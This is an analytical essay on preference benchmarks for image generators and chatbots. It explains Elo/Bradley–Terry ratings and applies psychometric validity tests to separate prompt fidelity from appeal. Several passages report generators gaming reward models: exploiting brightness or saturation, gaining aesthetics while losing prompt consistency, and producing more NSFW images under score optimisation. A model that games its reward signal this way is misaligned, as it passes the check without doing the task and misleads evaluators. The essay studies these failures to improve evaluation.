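# Separating instruction fidelity from appeal in preference benchmarks for generative models

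## Preference benchmarks and the qualities they combine

A preference benchmark ranks generative models, such as image generators and chatbots, by which of two outputs people like better. Suppose someone asks two image generators for a red bicycle leaning against a blue door, with a cat asleep in the basket. One produces exactly that, in flat grey light. The other shows a bicycle and a door in lovely evening sun but leaves out the cat. The person votes for the second picture. They may have cared more about the light than the cat, or they may not have noticed that the cat was missing. The benchmark records a win for the second generator either way. With enough such wins, its developer can report a higher rank and present it as evidence of better alignment.

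At least three qualities can sway a vote like this. Instruction fidelity is how far an output does what the request asked. For images, researchers also call it prompt adherence, and much of it can be checked, such as whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place. For text, it means answering the user's question correctly and keeping to limits such as a word count. Appeal is how much an output pleases a judge apart from its fidelity, through composition, light and texture in a picture, or through tone, length and formatting in a chatbot's answer. Safety means avoiding harm, such as unrequested sexualised pictures or help with a crime. These qualities can conflict, as when a chatbot writes an excellent phishing email on request, which is high in fidelity but poor in safety.

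### From votes to a rating

The best-known preference benchmark is Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023. A company now runs it as Arena, which also has leaderboards for images and video. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

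Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave visitors no list of criteria. They explain in *Chatbot Arena* that a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people, so they ask only which answer is better. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and they found that these votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This agreement is good evidence that the votes are more than noise, but it doesn't show which qualities either group was responding to.

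To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each AI model $m$ has a strength $\xi_m$, and the probability that $m$ beats a rival $m'$ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by one unit has about a 73% chance. In practice, a computer starts with the known votes and searches for the strengths that make them most probable. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to every model's strength leaves the predictions unchanged. A rating is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other ratings.

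Leaderboards usually print the result on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, which expresses the same idea with different constants:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{m'}-R_m)/400}}$$

One unit of $\xi$ equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7, Elo points. Chess officials update a player's rating as new games come in, which suits players who improve or decline. Arena switched to fitting all votes at once because it had every vote on file and most of its models don't change.

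Chiang and colleagues also point out that the estimates and their margins of error stay statistically sound even if real win rates don't follow the formula exactly. This supports using the ranking as a summary of votes. A narrow margin around a rating means that people's overall preference for a model is well established, but it doesn't explain why they prefer it.

### Models in place of voters

Human votes are slow and expensive, so developers often train a substitute. A reward model takes a prompt $c$ and an output $x$ and returns a score $R(x,c)$. For each pair in which a person preferred output $x_w$ to output $x_l$, a common training method adjusts the model to reduce

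$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{R(x_l,c)-R(x_w,c)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to single outputs instead of whole models. PickScore, a widely used reward model for images, was built this way. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), users of a web app typed prompts and chose the generated image they preferred, and the developers then trained a scoring model to predict the choices. They started from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text.

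Developers use such scores to filter training data, train and evaluate generators, and pick the best of several finished images. Whatever mixture of motives went into the original votes can therefore affect the product at several stages. Evaluating a generator with the same reward model used to train it is also nearly circular. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) objects that a single score compresses several preferences, which lets a generator exploit brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt.

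The other common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. In an early example, GPT-4 judged chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the practice as a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which are expensive to collect. A judge can grade one named quality or give a general verdict, depending on its prompt. Human ratings also depend on how the raters' instructions are worded.

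### Three meanings of "aligned"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "alignment". In image research, "text–image alignment" usually means only instruction fidelity. But when developers talk about aligning a generator with human preferences, they mean training it towards what people on average like. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) count instruction following and general preference as the two main focuses of alignment for image generators. They note that preference-based evaluators consider both, and that it remains unclear how these evaluators weigh the two when they conflict.

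A third usage concerns harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate reliable execution of tasks from avoiding bad social effects, and both from preventing a takeover by future AI systems (on which a vote between two pictures has no bearing). They argue that work advancing one of these ideals can set back another. In earlier philosophical work, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences and values as possible targets for alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal by their choices are not enough, since those preferences can be misinformed or harmful.

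"Better aligned" may mean that a model follows requests more closely, that it suits average taste better, or that it does less harm. A high place on a preference leaderboard is direct evidence of the second and, at best, indirect evidence of the other two. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) suggests how these meanings became blurred: when developers moved from training models to follow instructions to training them on preferences, the models' ordinary behaviour improved, but developers also got used to compressing complex values into a single judgement.

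Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, trace the difficulty to the question put to raters. Asking "which output do you prefer" loses the reason for the preference, they write, and may encourage raters to take shortcuts such as judging by length. They also give the best argument for broad questions, which is that they can pick up behaviour a rubric would miss because nobody thought to list it in advance. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep holding open votes, but a weaker reason to report the outcome as progress on any particular quality.

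### A vote with weights

Nobody knows how much weight voters put on each quality, and the weights surely differ between people. Invented ones are enough to show the problem. Let $a$ stand for a model's appeal and $f$ for its instruction fidelity, each in some agreed unit, and suppose that strength in the votes is

$$\xi = 0.7a + 0.3f$$

Model A's pictures are one unit better looking than model B's but one unit less faithful. A leads by $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, so it beats B with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, about 60%. On the Elo scale, the lead is $0.4 \times 173.7$, or about 69 points.

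That is a lot by leaderboard standards. First and tenth place are 63 points apart in the example chatbot ranking in *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the company's open-source ranking code, published under its earlier name, LMArena.

Now suppose that a developer releases a new version of a generator and its rating goes up by 69 points. With the same weights, any of these changes would produce the rise:

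| Change in appeal | Change in fidelity | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| +1.00 | −1.00 | +69 |
| +0.57 | 0 | +69 |
| +0.40 | +0.40 | +69 |
| 0 | +1.33 | +69 |

The top row describes a generator that has become worse at following requests. The developer could give up as much as 2.3 units of fidelity for each unit of appeal gained before the rating began to fall. More votes wouldn't help distinguish the rows, because they would only make the last column more precise.

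The example assumes that voters trade one quality against another at a fixed rate, but they may not. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) gives an image no reward unless its match with the prompt, as measured by CLIP, clears a threshold, and beauty counts only for images that pass. Voters who followed this rule and checked carefully would reject the bicycle with the empty basket, but open voting sites don't give visitors such a rule. For chatbots, Arena partly corrects for appeal with style control, which estimates ratings with features such as length and formatting held equal.

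### What a rising score leaves open

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give a real case of about the same size as the invented one. They trained the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0 further with separate reward models for prompt alignment, aesthetics and portraits, and its rating in a text-to-image arena rose from 1115 to 1193. By the Elo formula, the new version should beat the old one about 61% of the time. The report presents its results as consistent gains in aesthetic quality and prompt adherence, among other things.

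The 78 points alone can't establish either gain. Better evidence comes from a separate test in the same report, Qwen-Image-Bench, in which a judge model grades five qualities separately from 0 to 100. The grade for alignment with the prompt rose from 57.64 to 59.28, and the grade for aesthetics from 57.10 to 58.67. Creative generation rose far more, from 58.22 to 64.94. So fidelity probably did improve modestly, but the larger improvements were elsewhere, which the arena rating could not show. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of the field, think that evaluations of image generators often overestimate progress because they favour how pictures look over whether their structure and causal logic hold up.

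Safety is the easiest of the three qualities for a preference score to miss. *EvalTree* (2025) used an automatic moderation tool to find votes in Chatbot Arena where one answer was toxic and the other wasn't. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.89% of these pairs, and it won or tied in 71.98%. The non-toxic answer was often a refusal, so some voters may have chosen the toxic one because it did what they asked, and their votes look the same as those of voters who were indifferent to harm. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the traits that preference data encourage, likewise finds that arena votes do almost nothing to encourage less harmful answers.

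Penalties for harmful responses are also diluted because toxic prompts are rare, making up only 4.72% of those in the *EvalTree* analysis. Even if voters always punished harm, a model that lost every vote on those prompts and split the rest evenly would have a win rate of about 47.6%, a loss of about 16 Elo points. A modest gain in appeal would offset that loss.

Optimizing images for a preference score can make them less safe. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the random noise from which each image starts, step by step, to raise its PickScore, and left the generators unchanged. The prompts were harmless, like a photo of a woman holding a phone. The share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

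The evidence on fidelity is more mixed. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS, a reward model built from human preferences. They then tested the results on WISE, a benchmark where an LLM judge grades consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. WISE combines these grades using published weights of 0.7 for consistency, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for aesthetics. In the larger model, aesthetics rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism also dropped, so the total fell from 0.469 to 0.451. Under the invented weights above, with 0.7 for aesthetics and 0.3 for consistency, the total would instead rise from 0.517 to 0.582. Whether the training made the model better or worse therefore depends on the weights, which readers can discover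 only because WISE publishes its weights and separate grades.

The smaller model's consistency grade on WISE rose from 0.242 to 0.296, and its aesthetics grade rose too, so training on preferences doesn't necessarily reduce fidelity. But when Hong and colleagues tracked the smaller model during training with other automatic measures, its scores for compositional correctness and semantic consistency fell. Both sets of measures were supposed to capture fidelity, so reporting fidelity separately isn't enough. Someone also has to check that a score labeled "fidelity" measures it. Psychologists developed formal tests for this kind of problem decades ago.

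## Testing whether two scores measure different things

Anxiety can't be observed directly, so a psychologist who writes a test for it can check the scores only against other imperfect signs, such as sweaty palms or a friend's opinion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to reason from such signs. They call anxiety a construct, an attribute that people are assumed to have and that shows in how they do on a test. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores reflect the construct.

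Instruction fidelity and appeal are constructs too. A program can count the cats in a picture, but no list of counts fully captures whether the picture follows the request, and two people may interpret the same request differently.

### Evidence for a construct

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too. Other correlations help to decide which. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which ambition ought to predict. Of the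 two explanations, only anxiety fits the whole pattern. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of predictions around a construct such as anxiety its nomological network.

A new measure can replace the one researchers first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, and later trusted them over their own skin. Similarly, developers might first test an automatic checklist of requested objects against people's ratings of fidelity, then trust it over those ratings if they find that it detects missing objects that people overlook.

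Validity also comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 16% of the variation in a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge is irrelevant, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two scores have in common.

### A matrix of two qualities and two methods

Two scores can agree because they measure the same thing or because they share a collection method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring each of at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

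Suppose that a researcher has 500 generated pictures, each made for a different prompt. A panel rates every picture for fidelity and for appeal in the same sitting. One program checks whether the requested objects are present, and another scores beauty without seeing the prompt. With invented numbers, the correlations across the 500 pictures might be:

| | Fidelity, people | Appeal, people | Fidelity, automatic |
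|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, people | 0.60 | | |
| Fidelity, automatic | **0.70** | 0.25 | |
| Appeal, automatic | 0.25 | **0.65** | 0.30 |

The bold figures compare measures of the same quality by different methods. They are high, so people and programs largely agree about which pictures are faithful and which are attractive. This agreement is evidence of convergent validity.

For discriminant validity, the bold figures should exceed the correlations between different qualities. They are well above 0.25, the correlation when both the quality and the method differ, but only slightly above 0.60, the correlation between the panel's two ratings. Campbell and Fiske consider the second comparison harder to pass and found that measures of people usually fail it. They also require the qualities to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used, but this table has only two qualities,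 so there is no pattern to compare.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.25 reflects the method effect. Fidelity and appeal seem much more closely related when the same people rate both. For the programs, the gap is only 0.05. Someone with only the panel's ratings might conclude from the 0.60 that faithful pictures tend to be attractive, but much of that figure comes from how the ratings were made.

Real correlation tables are often worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint one by Mayo, who measured the intelligence and effort of 166 people by peer ratings and by objective measures. The two peer ratings correlated 0.66, but the two objective measures only 0.10. Peer-rated intelligence correlated 0.46 with both objective intelligence and objective effort, so it tracked the trait it was meant to measure no better than it tracked the other one. In another study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy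 and honesty correlated 0.74, while peer-rated courtesy correlated only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test.

This test works only if the methods are independent. If the fidelity program had been trained on the panel's votes, it would have picked up the panel's habits, and the 0.70 would be weak evidence. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between very different ones. They also warn that discrimination is never complete. The table can show that a fidelity score differs from these measures of appeal, but the score might still reflect realism, which nobody measured.

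### Correcting for noisy ratings

Random error in ratings lowers correlations. If a panel would give somewhat different scores on another day, even two ratings of the same quality can't correlate perfectly. The usual correction goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives it as

$$R_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

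where $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities, the shares of variation in each score that aren't measurement error. Say the panel's reliability is 0.80 for fidelity and 0.70 for appeal. The observed 0.60 then becomes

$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.70}} \approx 0.80$$

This can change the conclusion drawn from the table. If both programs have a reliability of 0.95, the two bold correlations also rise to about 0.80, and the panel's ratings no longer pass the harder test. People's ratings of fidelity and appeal would then be as closely related as two measures of the same quality.

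But the correction assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated. That is doubtful when one person gives both ratings in the same sitting, since a passing good mood would raise both. Campbell and Fiske note that errors within one method tend to be correlated, which inflates the correlations even before correction. In the invented example, the six corrected correlations can't all be true. Each picture has a difference between fidelity and appeal as rated by the panel, and another as scored by the programs. With all scores on a common scale, the corrected correlations imply that the panel's difference minus the programs' has a variance of about −0.25, and a variance can't be negative. So the 0.80 is probably too high. Schumacker similarly treats a corrected correlation above 1 as a sign that the errors aren't random.

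### Looking for latent factors

Factor analysis deals with the whole table at once. It treats the observed scores as the results of a few latent factors, which nobody observes directly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, write the general model as

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \boldsymbol{\nu} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\boldsymbol{\eta}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the list of scores for case $i$ (a picture in the example above, an AI model in their study), $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ is the average of each score, $\boldsymbol{\eta}_i$ holds the case's values on the factors, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ is what the factors leave unexplained. The loadings in $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ say how strongly each score depends on each factor. If $\boldsymbol{\Phi}$ contains the covariances among the factors and $\mathbf{E}$ those of the unexplained parts, the scores should have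 the covariances

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\boldsymbol{\Phi}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}^\top + \mathbf{E}$$

An analyst chooses the number of factors and which scores depend on each, has a computer estimate the values, and checks how well the predicted table matches the real one.

We can test by hand whether one factor is enough to explain the invented table, which has four scores: 1 (fidelity, people), 2 (appeal, people), 3 (fidelity, automatic) and 4 (appeal, automatic). If one factor, such as overall quality, explained all the correlations, the correlation between any two scores would be the product of their loadings, $r_{jk} = \lambda_j\lambda_k$. Then $r_{12}r_{34}$, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$ would all be equal, because each would be the product of the same four loadings. They are 0.18, 0.455 and 0.0625, so one factor isn't enough.

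Separate factors for fidelity and appeal, with correlation $\phi$ between them, explain the large middle value. However, they still require $r_{12}r_{34}$ to equal $r_{14}r_{23}$, and the first product is 0.18 while the second is 0.0625. The model also needs a factor for the panel itself, which raises or lowers both of its ratings together. With this factor added, and assuming that the two programs share no such factor, the equations give $\phi \approx 0.37$. Of the 0.60 correlation between the panel's two ratings, about 0.21 comes from a real link between fidelity and appeal and about 0.39 from the panel factor.

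The same ratings give a correlation between the two qualities of 0.60 as observed, 0.80 after Spearman's correction, or 0.37 after allowing for a method effect. The last estimate is the most believable here, but it isn't proven. The method-effect model has six unknowns and the table has six correlations, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the model. Adding safety as a third quality would give more correlations than unknowns, so the model could then fail to fit the data.

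Choosing the number of factors also takes judgment. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied factor analysis to 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two 69% and three 77%, and only the three-factor version met the usual standard of fit. One check against random data also supported three factors, but a variant of it supported two. One of the three factors, strictness in refusing, was almost unrelated to another defined by TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer (a correlation of 0.01). This is the strongest reason to doubt a single safety score, because an average over the eight benchmarks would blend the two factors.

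Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the most natural factor model with both traits and methods often fails to reach a solution or gives negative variances, even on data simulated to suit it. They return to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but they measure each combination of trait and method with several questions instead of one and estimate all the correlations together, corrected for measurement error. They then formally test whether, for example, the average same-trait correlation exceeds the average different-trait correlation. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 students, using five qualities, such as interest and achievement, each measured in five school subjects.

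For pictures, this would mean measuring fidelity with separate questions about objects, colours and positions, and appeal with separate questions about light and composition. Marsh and colleagues also do not assume that method effects are merely a nuisance. This seems right for AI. People may have good reason to disagree with an object detector about fidelity, because they understand what the prompt implied.

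### From scores to single questions

Item response theory works with individual test questions, or items, instead of total scores. The simplest version has one parameter per item, its difficulty $b_j$, and gives each AI model an ability $\theta_i$. The probability that model $i$ gets item $j$ right is

$$P(y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an item in place of the rival. A generator with ability 1 usually succeeds on an item of difficulty 0, perhaps "draw one red bicycle", but has about a 27% chance of succeeding on one of difficulty 2, perhaps "put the cat in the basket".

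The formula can help test whether two sets of items measure different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues did this for pairs drawn from 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict the hidden results no better than a single one, one ability is enough to describe the pair.

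The one-parameter version assumes that every item tests the same ability and separates strong models from weak ones equally well. It also can't describe two abilities that move in opposite directions unless the analyst first reverses one set of scores. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a poor result as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it's invalid.

### When better models are better at everything

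A correlation across models can differ enormously from the correlation within a prompt. Suppose that the fidelity $F$ and appeal $A$ of model $i$'s picture for prompt $p$ both depend on its general ability $g_i$, plus separate luck:

$$F_{ip} = g_i + e_{ip}, \qquad A_{ip} = g_i + u_{ip}$$

Let $g$ have a variance of 1 across models, and let $e$ and $u$ be unrelated, each with a variance of 9. If many models draw the same prompt, the correlation between fidelity and appeal across their pictures is $1/(1+9) = 0.10$. But a leaderboard averages each model's scores over many prompts. With 100 prompts, the variances of the averaged $e$ and $u$ fall to 0.09 each, and the correlation between the models' average scores rises to $1/1.09$, or about 0.92.

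Both figures are correct. The 0.92 means that models which make prettier pictures on average also tend to follow prompts better on average. The link is weak between individual pictures, so the prettiness of two pictures is poor evidence of which is more faithful. Among several pictures that one model makes for one prompt, $g$ doesn't vary and the correlation is zero, so a developer who used a beauty score to pick the best of them would gain no fidelity.

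The high correlation also might not hold among leading models of similar ability. The variance of $g$ among them might be only 0.05, which would lower the correlation between their averages to about 0.36. Appeal could then stop being a useful guide to fidelity for the models people compare most closely.

General ability does seem to matter this much for language models. Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They used a bifactor model, in which each item depends on general ability and on a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor was closely tied to model size and accounted for much of the agreement among the benchmarks. The factor specific to IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, had no significant relation to size and depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the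 models. This is some evidence that following instructions is partly separate from general ability, at least when a program can check the instructions.

Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main shared dimension from benchmark scores before comparing them. This makes sense for finding what is specific to a benchmark, but it can remove too much. More capable models may follow requests better because they understand them better, and that understanding is part of fidelity.

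### Halo or a real link

The term "halo effect" dates from 1920, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated 0.63. He thought this was too high, based only on common sense about what the correlation should be, and concluded that a general impression of the person was influencing both ratings. Campbell and Fiske object that a high correlation might equally mean the traits are really correlated, and that distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring several traits by several methods.

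Common sense is an even weaker guide with pictures. A hand with seven fingers makes a portrait both less faithful and less attractive, so honest ratings of the two qualities should correlate to some extent. Studies of image ratings report such correlations, but the figures alone don't show how much of the correlation comes from a halo effect.

Having one group of people rate fidelity and another rate appeal would prevent one person's mood from affecting both ratings, but it wouldn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If warm evening light makes most people less likely to notice a missing cat, one group's fidelity ratings will still correlate with the other group's appeal ratings.

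A more convincing test is an experiment in which the researcher improves the lighting in a picture, leaves every requested object unchanged, and asks new people to rate its fidelity. If the prompt didn't specify the lighting, any increase in the rating is a halo effect. Removing a requested object, such as a cat, while keeping the lighting the same tests whether the rating responds to fidelity at all. Cronbach and Meehl recommended a similar approach for tests of people, deliberately changing the attribute and checking whether the test scores change.

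*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges in four subject areas, using some edits that changed only a text's style and others that changed what it claimed. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the content did. Such judges would agree closely with themselves, and perhaps with one another, partly because they missed the same changes.

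### Qualities made of unrelated parts

Desai and colleagues use the APGAR score for newborn babies as an example of a composite, a score whose parts needn't correlate with one another. APGAR adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby with a good heart rate but poor breathing still needs help, so breathing belongs in the score whether or not it correlates with the other parts.

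The ordinary factor model treats a quality such as anxiety as a cause of several symptoms, so the symptoms should correlate, and one that doesn't correlate with the rest may be a bad measure. In a composite, the parts together define the quality, so they need not correlate. Safety may well be a composite. A chatbot that never helps with crime might still give dangerous medical advice, and a low correlation between tests of the two wouldn't make either test invalid. Fidelity could be partly composite as well, since a generator can be good at colours and bad at counting.

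Trying to make a benchmark's parts correlate can do harm, because high internal consistency (close agreement among a test's items) may lower validity, as Cronbach and Meehl warn. For example, a safety benchmark could reach high consistency by asking 500 questions about weapons and none about other risks.

A developer whose test items disagree can say afterwards that the quality is a composite of many parts. This defence is convincing only if the developer lists the parts in advance and explains why each belongs. Weighting the parts is also a matter of judgment, as it is in WISE, so it's better to publish a separate score for each part, especially for safety.

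### Do these tools transfer to AI?

The case for using psychologists' methods is that AI evaluators face the same problem psychologists originally did. They have scores but no agreed answer key, and names such as "reasoning" or "alignment" imply more than the scores establish. Campbell and Fiske's logic doesn't require human subjects. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose treating paraphrases, translations and longer conversations as the different "methods", so that a language model's sensitivity to wording isn't mistaken for a difference in ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish results for every test question, which would let outsiders run analyses like these. AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can generate thousands of outputs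 and alter one detail at a time.

The main objection is that there may be too few independent subjects. Factor analysis normally uses hundreds of people whose scores don't depend on one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) computed a multitrait-multimethod matrix of personality scores from only 25 models. Even with 25 independent subjects, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.27 to 0.80 for a correlation of 0.60, and −0.16 to 0.59 for a correlation of 0.25. The method effect in the invented table is clear enough with 500 pictures, but with 25 subjects it could easily be chance.

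Models aren't independent of one another. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified or merged copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than test results from 4,000 people would. They also reassigned questions to benchmarks at random and found that flexible factor models could still fit well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks' names describe real abilities.

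In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people. They left out factor analysis because nobody knows what a proper sample of models would be. The scores held up fairly well under small changes of wording, and the tests correlated with one another as theory predicted. But the scores did not predict how the models behaved when writing reference letters or recommending places to live, and some of the correlations with behaviour were negative. This is a strong argument against borrowing human questionnaires, but a weaker one against borrowing psychologists' ways of checking them, since comparing the questionnaires with a very different method exposed the failure.

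Reliability figures can mislead too. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. It depended mostly on the set of answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, making the answers vary more in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Anyone who put 0.52 into Spearman's formula as the judge's reliability would be correcting for errors the judge hadn't made. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, showing that the judge accepted 10.4% of points that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were there.

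Existing benchmarks also rarely fit Campbell and Fiske's design. Desai and colleagues note that benchmark developers didn't systematically vary the quality being measured and the method of measuring it, and often didn't define the quality precisely. A weak correlation between two tests of "bias" may then mean that one test is bad or that the two define bias differently.

Most of these objections apply to studies that treat each model as one subject. They are much weaker when each output is a subject, as with the 500 pictures, because a researcher can sample as many outputs as needed from a known set of prompts and have every one scored for both qualities by both methods. Such a study can show whether a fidelity score is really measuring appeal in those pictures. To extend the result to other generators, researchers would have to repeat the study on several that don't share a base model.

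## What raters of generated images are asked to judge

People who rate generated images are asked different questions. Some pick whichever picture they like. Others follow written rules about which quality comes first, or score each quality separately. Developers train reward models on all of these answers, and someone who sees only the resulting score can't tell which question the raters were asked.

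### Personal preference

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the most open version of the task, the web app behind PickScore. Users choose between two images made for their own prompt or call a tie, and the app replaces the losing image with a new one for the next vote. The instruction reads "Click the image you personally prefer", according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). It mentions neither fidelity nor beauty, so users decide for themselves which matters more when the two conflict. The 2026 paper's experiment with faces suggests that such wording matters.

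A good argument for asking this way is that the person who typed the prompt knows what they had in mind, including details they didn't type. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to guess which image the user had chosen, they scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (they earned half a point when either they or the user, but not both, called a tie). Taste presumably explains some of the disagreement between users and outsiders, but some may come from how well each image matched an intention that outsiders couldn't see.

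PickScore scored 70.5% on the same task, a slim lead on 500 test examples over people who had no training in what users like. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt.

### Rules for when qualities conflict

For the HPD v2 dataset in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired contractors to rank several images made for one prompt by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering both image quality and the match with the text. Raters are told to prefer a clearly more appealing image even when another matches the prompt better. They use the match with the prompt to decide only when the images are about equally appealing. In one worked example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns on its head. An image with elf ears instead of horns wins because the other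 image is blurry and deformed.

With $a$ for appeal, $f$ for instruction fidelity and $\delta$ for the largest gap in appeal that still counts as "about equal", the rule is roughly

$$A \text{ beats } B \text{ if } \begin{cases} a_A - a_B > \delta, \text{ or} \\ |a_A - a_B| \le \delta \ \text{ and } \ f_A > f_B \end{cases}$$

Unlike in a vote with fixed weights, extra fidelity can make up for plainer looks only within the margin $\delta$.

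Such votes therefore measure different things depending on which images the raters compare. Suppose that gaps in appeal are normally distributed around zero and that $\delta$ is 1. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 2, fidelity decides about 38% of comparisons. If the generators become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, fidelity decides about 95%, even though the instructions haven't changed.

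Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts before generating the images. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the style of two named artists became one sentence asking for a regal depiction of Isis. The rewriting made the raters' job easier, since the style words often contradicted one another, but it also removed requests that a generator could have failed to follow.

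Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a longer procedure for ImageRewardDB, the dataset in *ImageReward*. Raters first scored each image from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the text, for "fidelity" and overall. They ticked boxes for problems such as deformed bodies, violence or sexual content, and then ranked all the images for the prompt. Xu and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean both realism and good looks. For example, Spider-Man should have two legs, and a picture that earns a 7 has no errors and is beautiful.

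Their rules usually put realism and harmlessness above the match with the text. An image that matches the text clearly better can still win if it is only slightly worse on the other two and its flaws aren't in a sensitive area, such as a person's body. Unlike the Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 instructions, these rules explicitly include safety, although the final ranking still combines it with everything else.

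Raters can't submit a ranking that contradicts their earlier scores. This keeps the data consistent, but it means agreement between the scores and the ranking isn't independent evidence that either is right.

The separate scores may not be fully independent either. Images from prompts with a larger share of stock phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed" generally scored higher on all three scales, including the match with the text. Xu and colleagues conclude that the phrases improve the match. It seems at least as likely that these prompts described fewer things for the model to get wrong, or that polished pictures made raters more lenient when judging the match.

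In *HPSv3* (2025), Ma, Shui and colleagues return to asking raters for a single choice between two images. They tell raters to consider the match with the prompt, aesthetic quality and overall coherence, but do not rank these criteria. Two raters could therefore both follow the instructions and choose different images.

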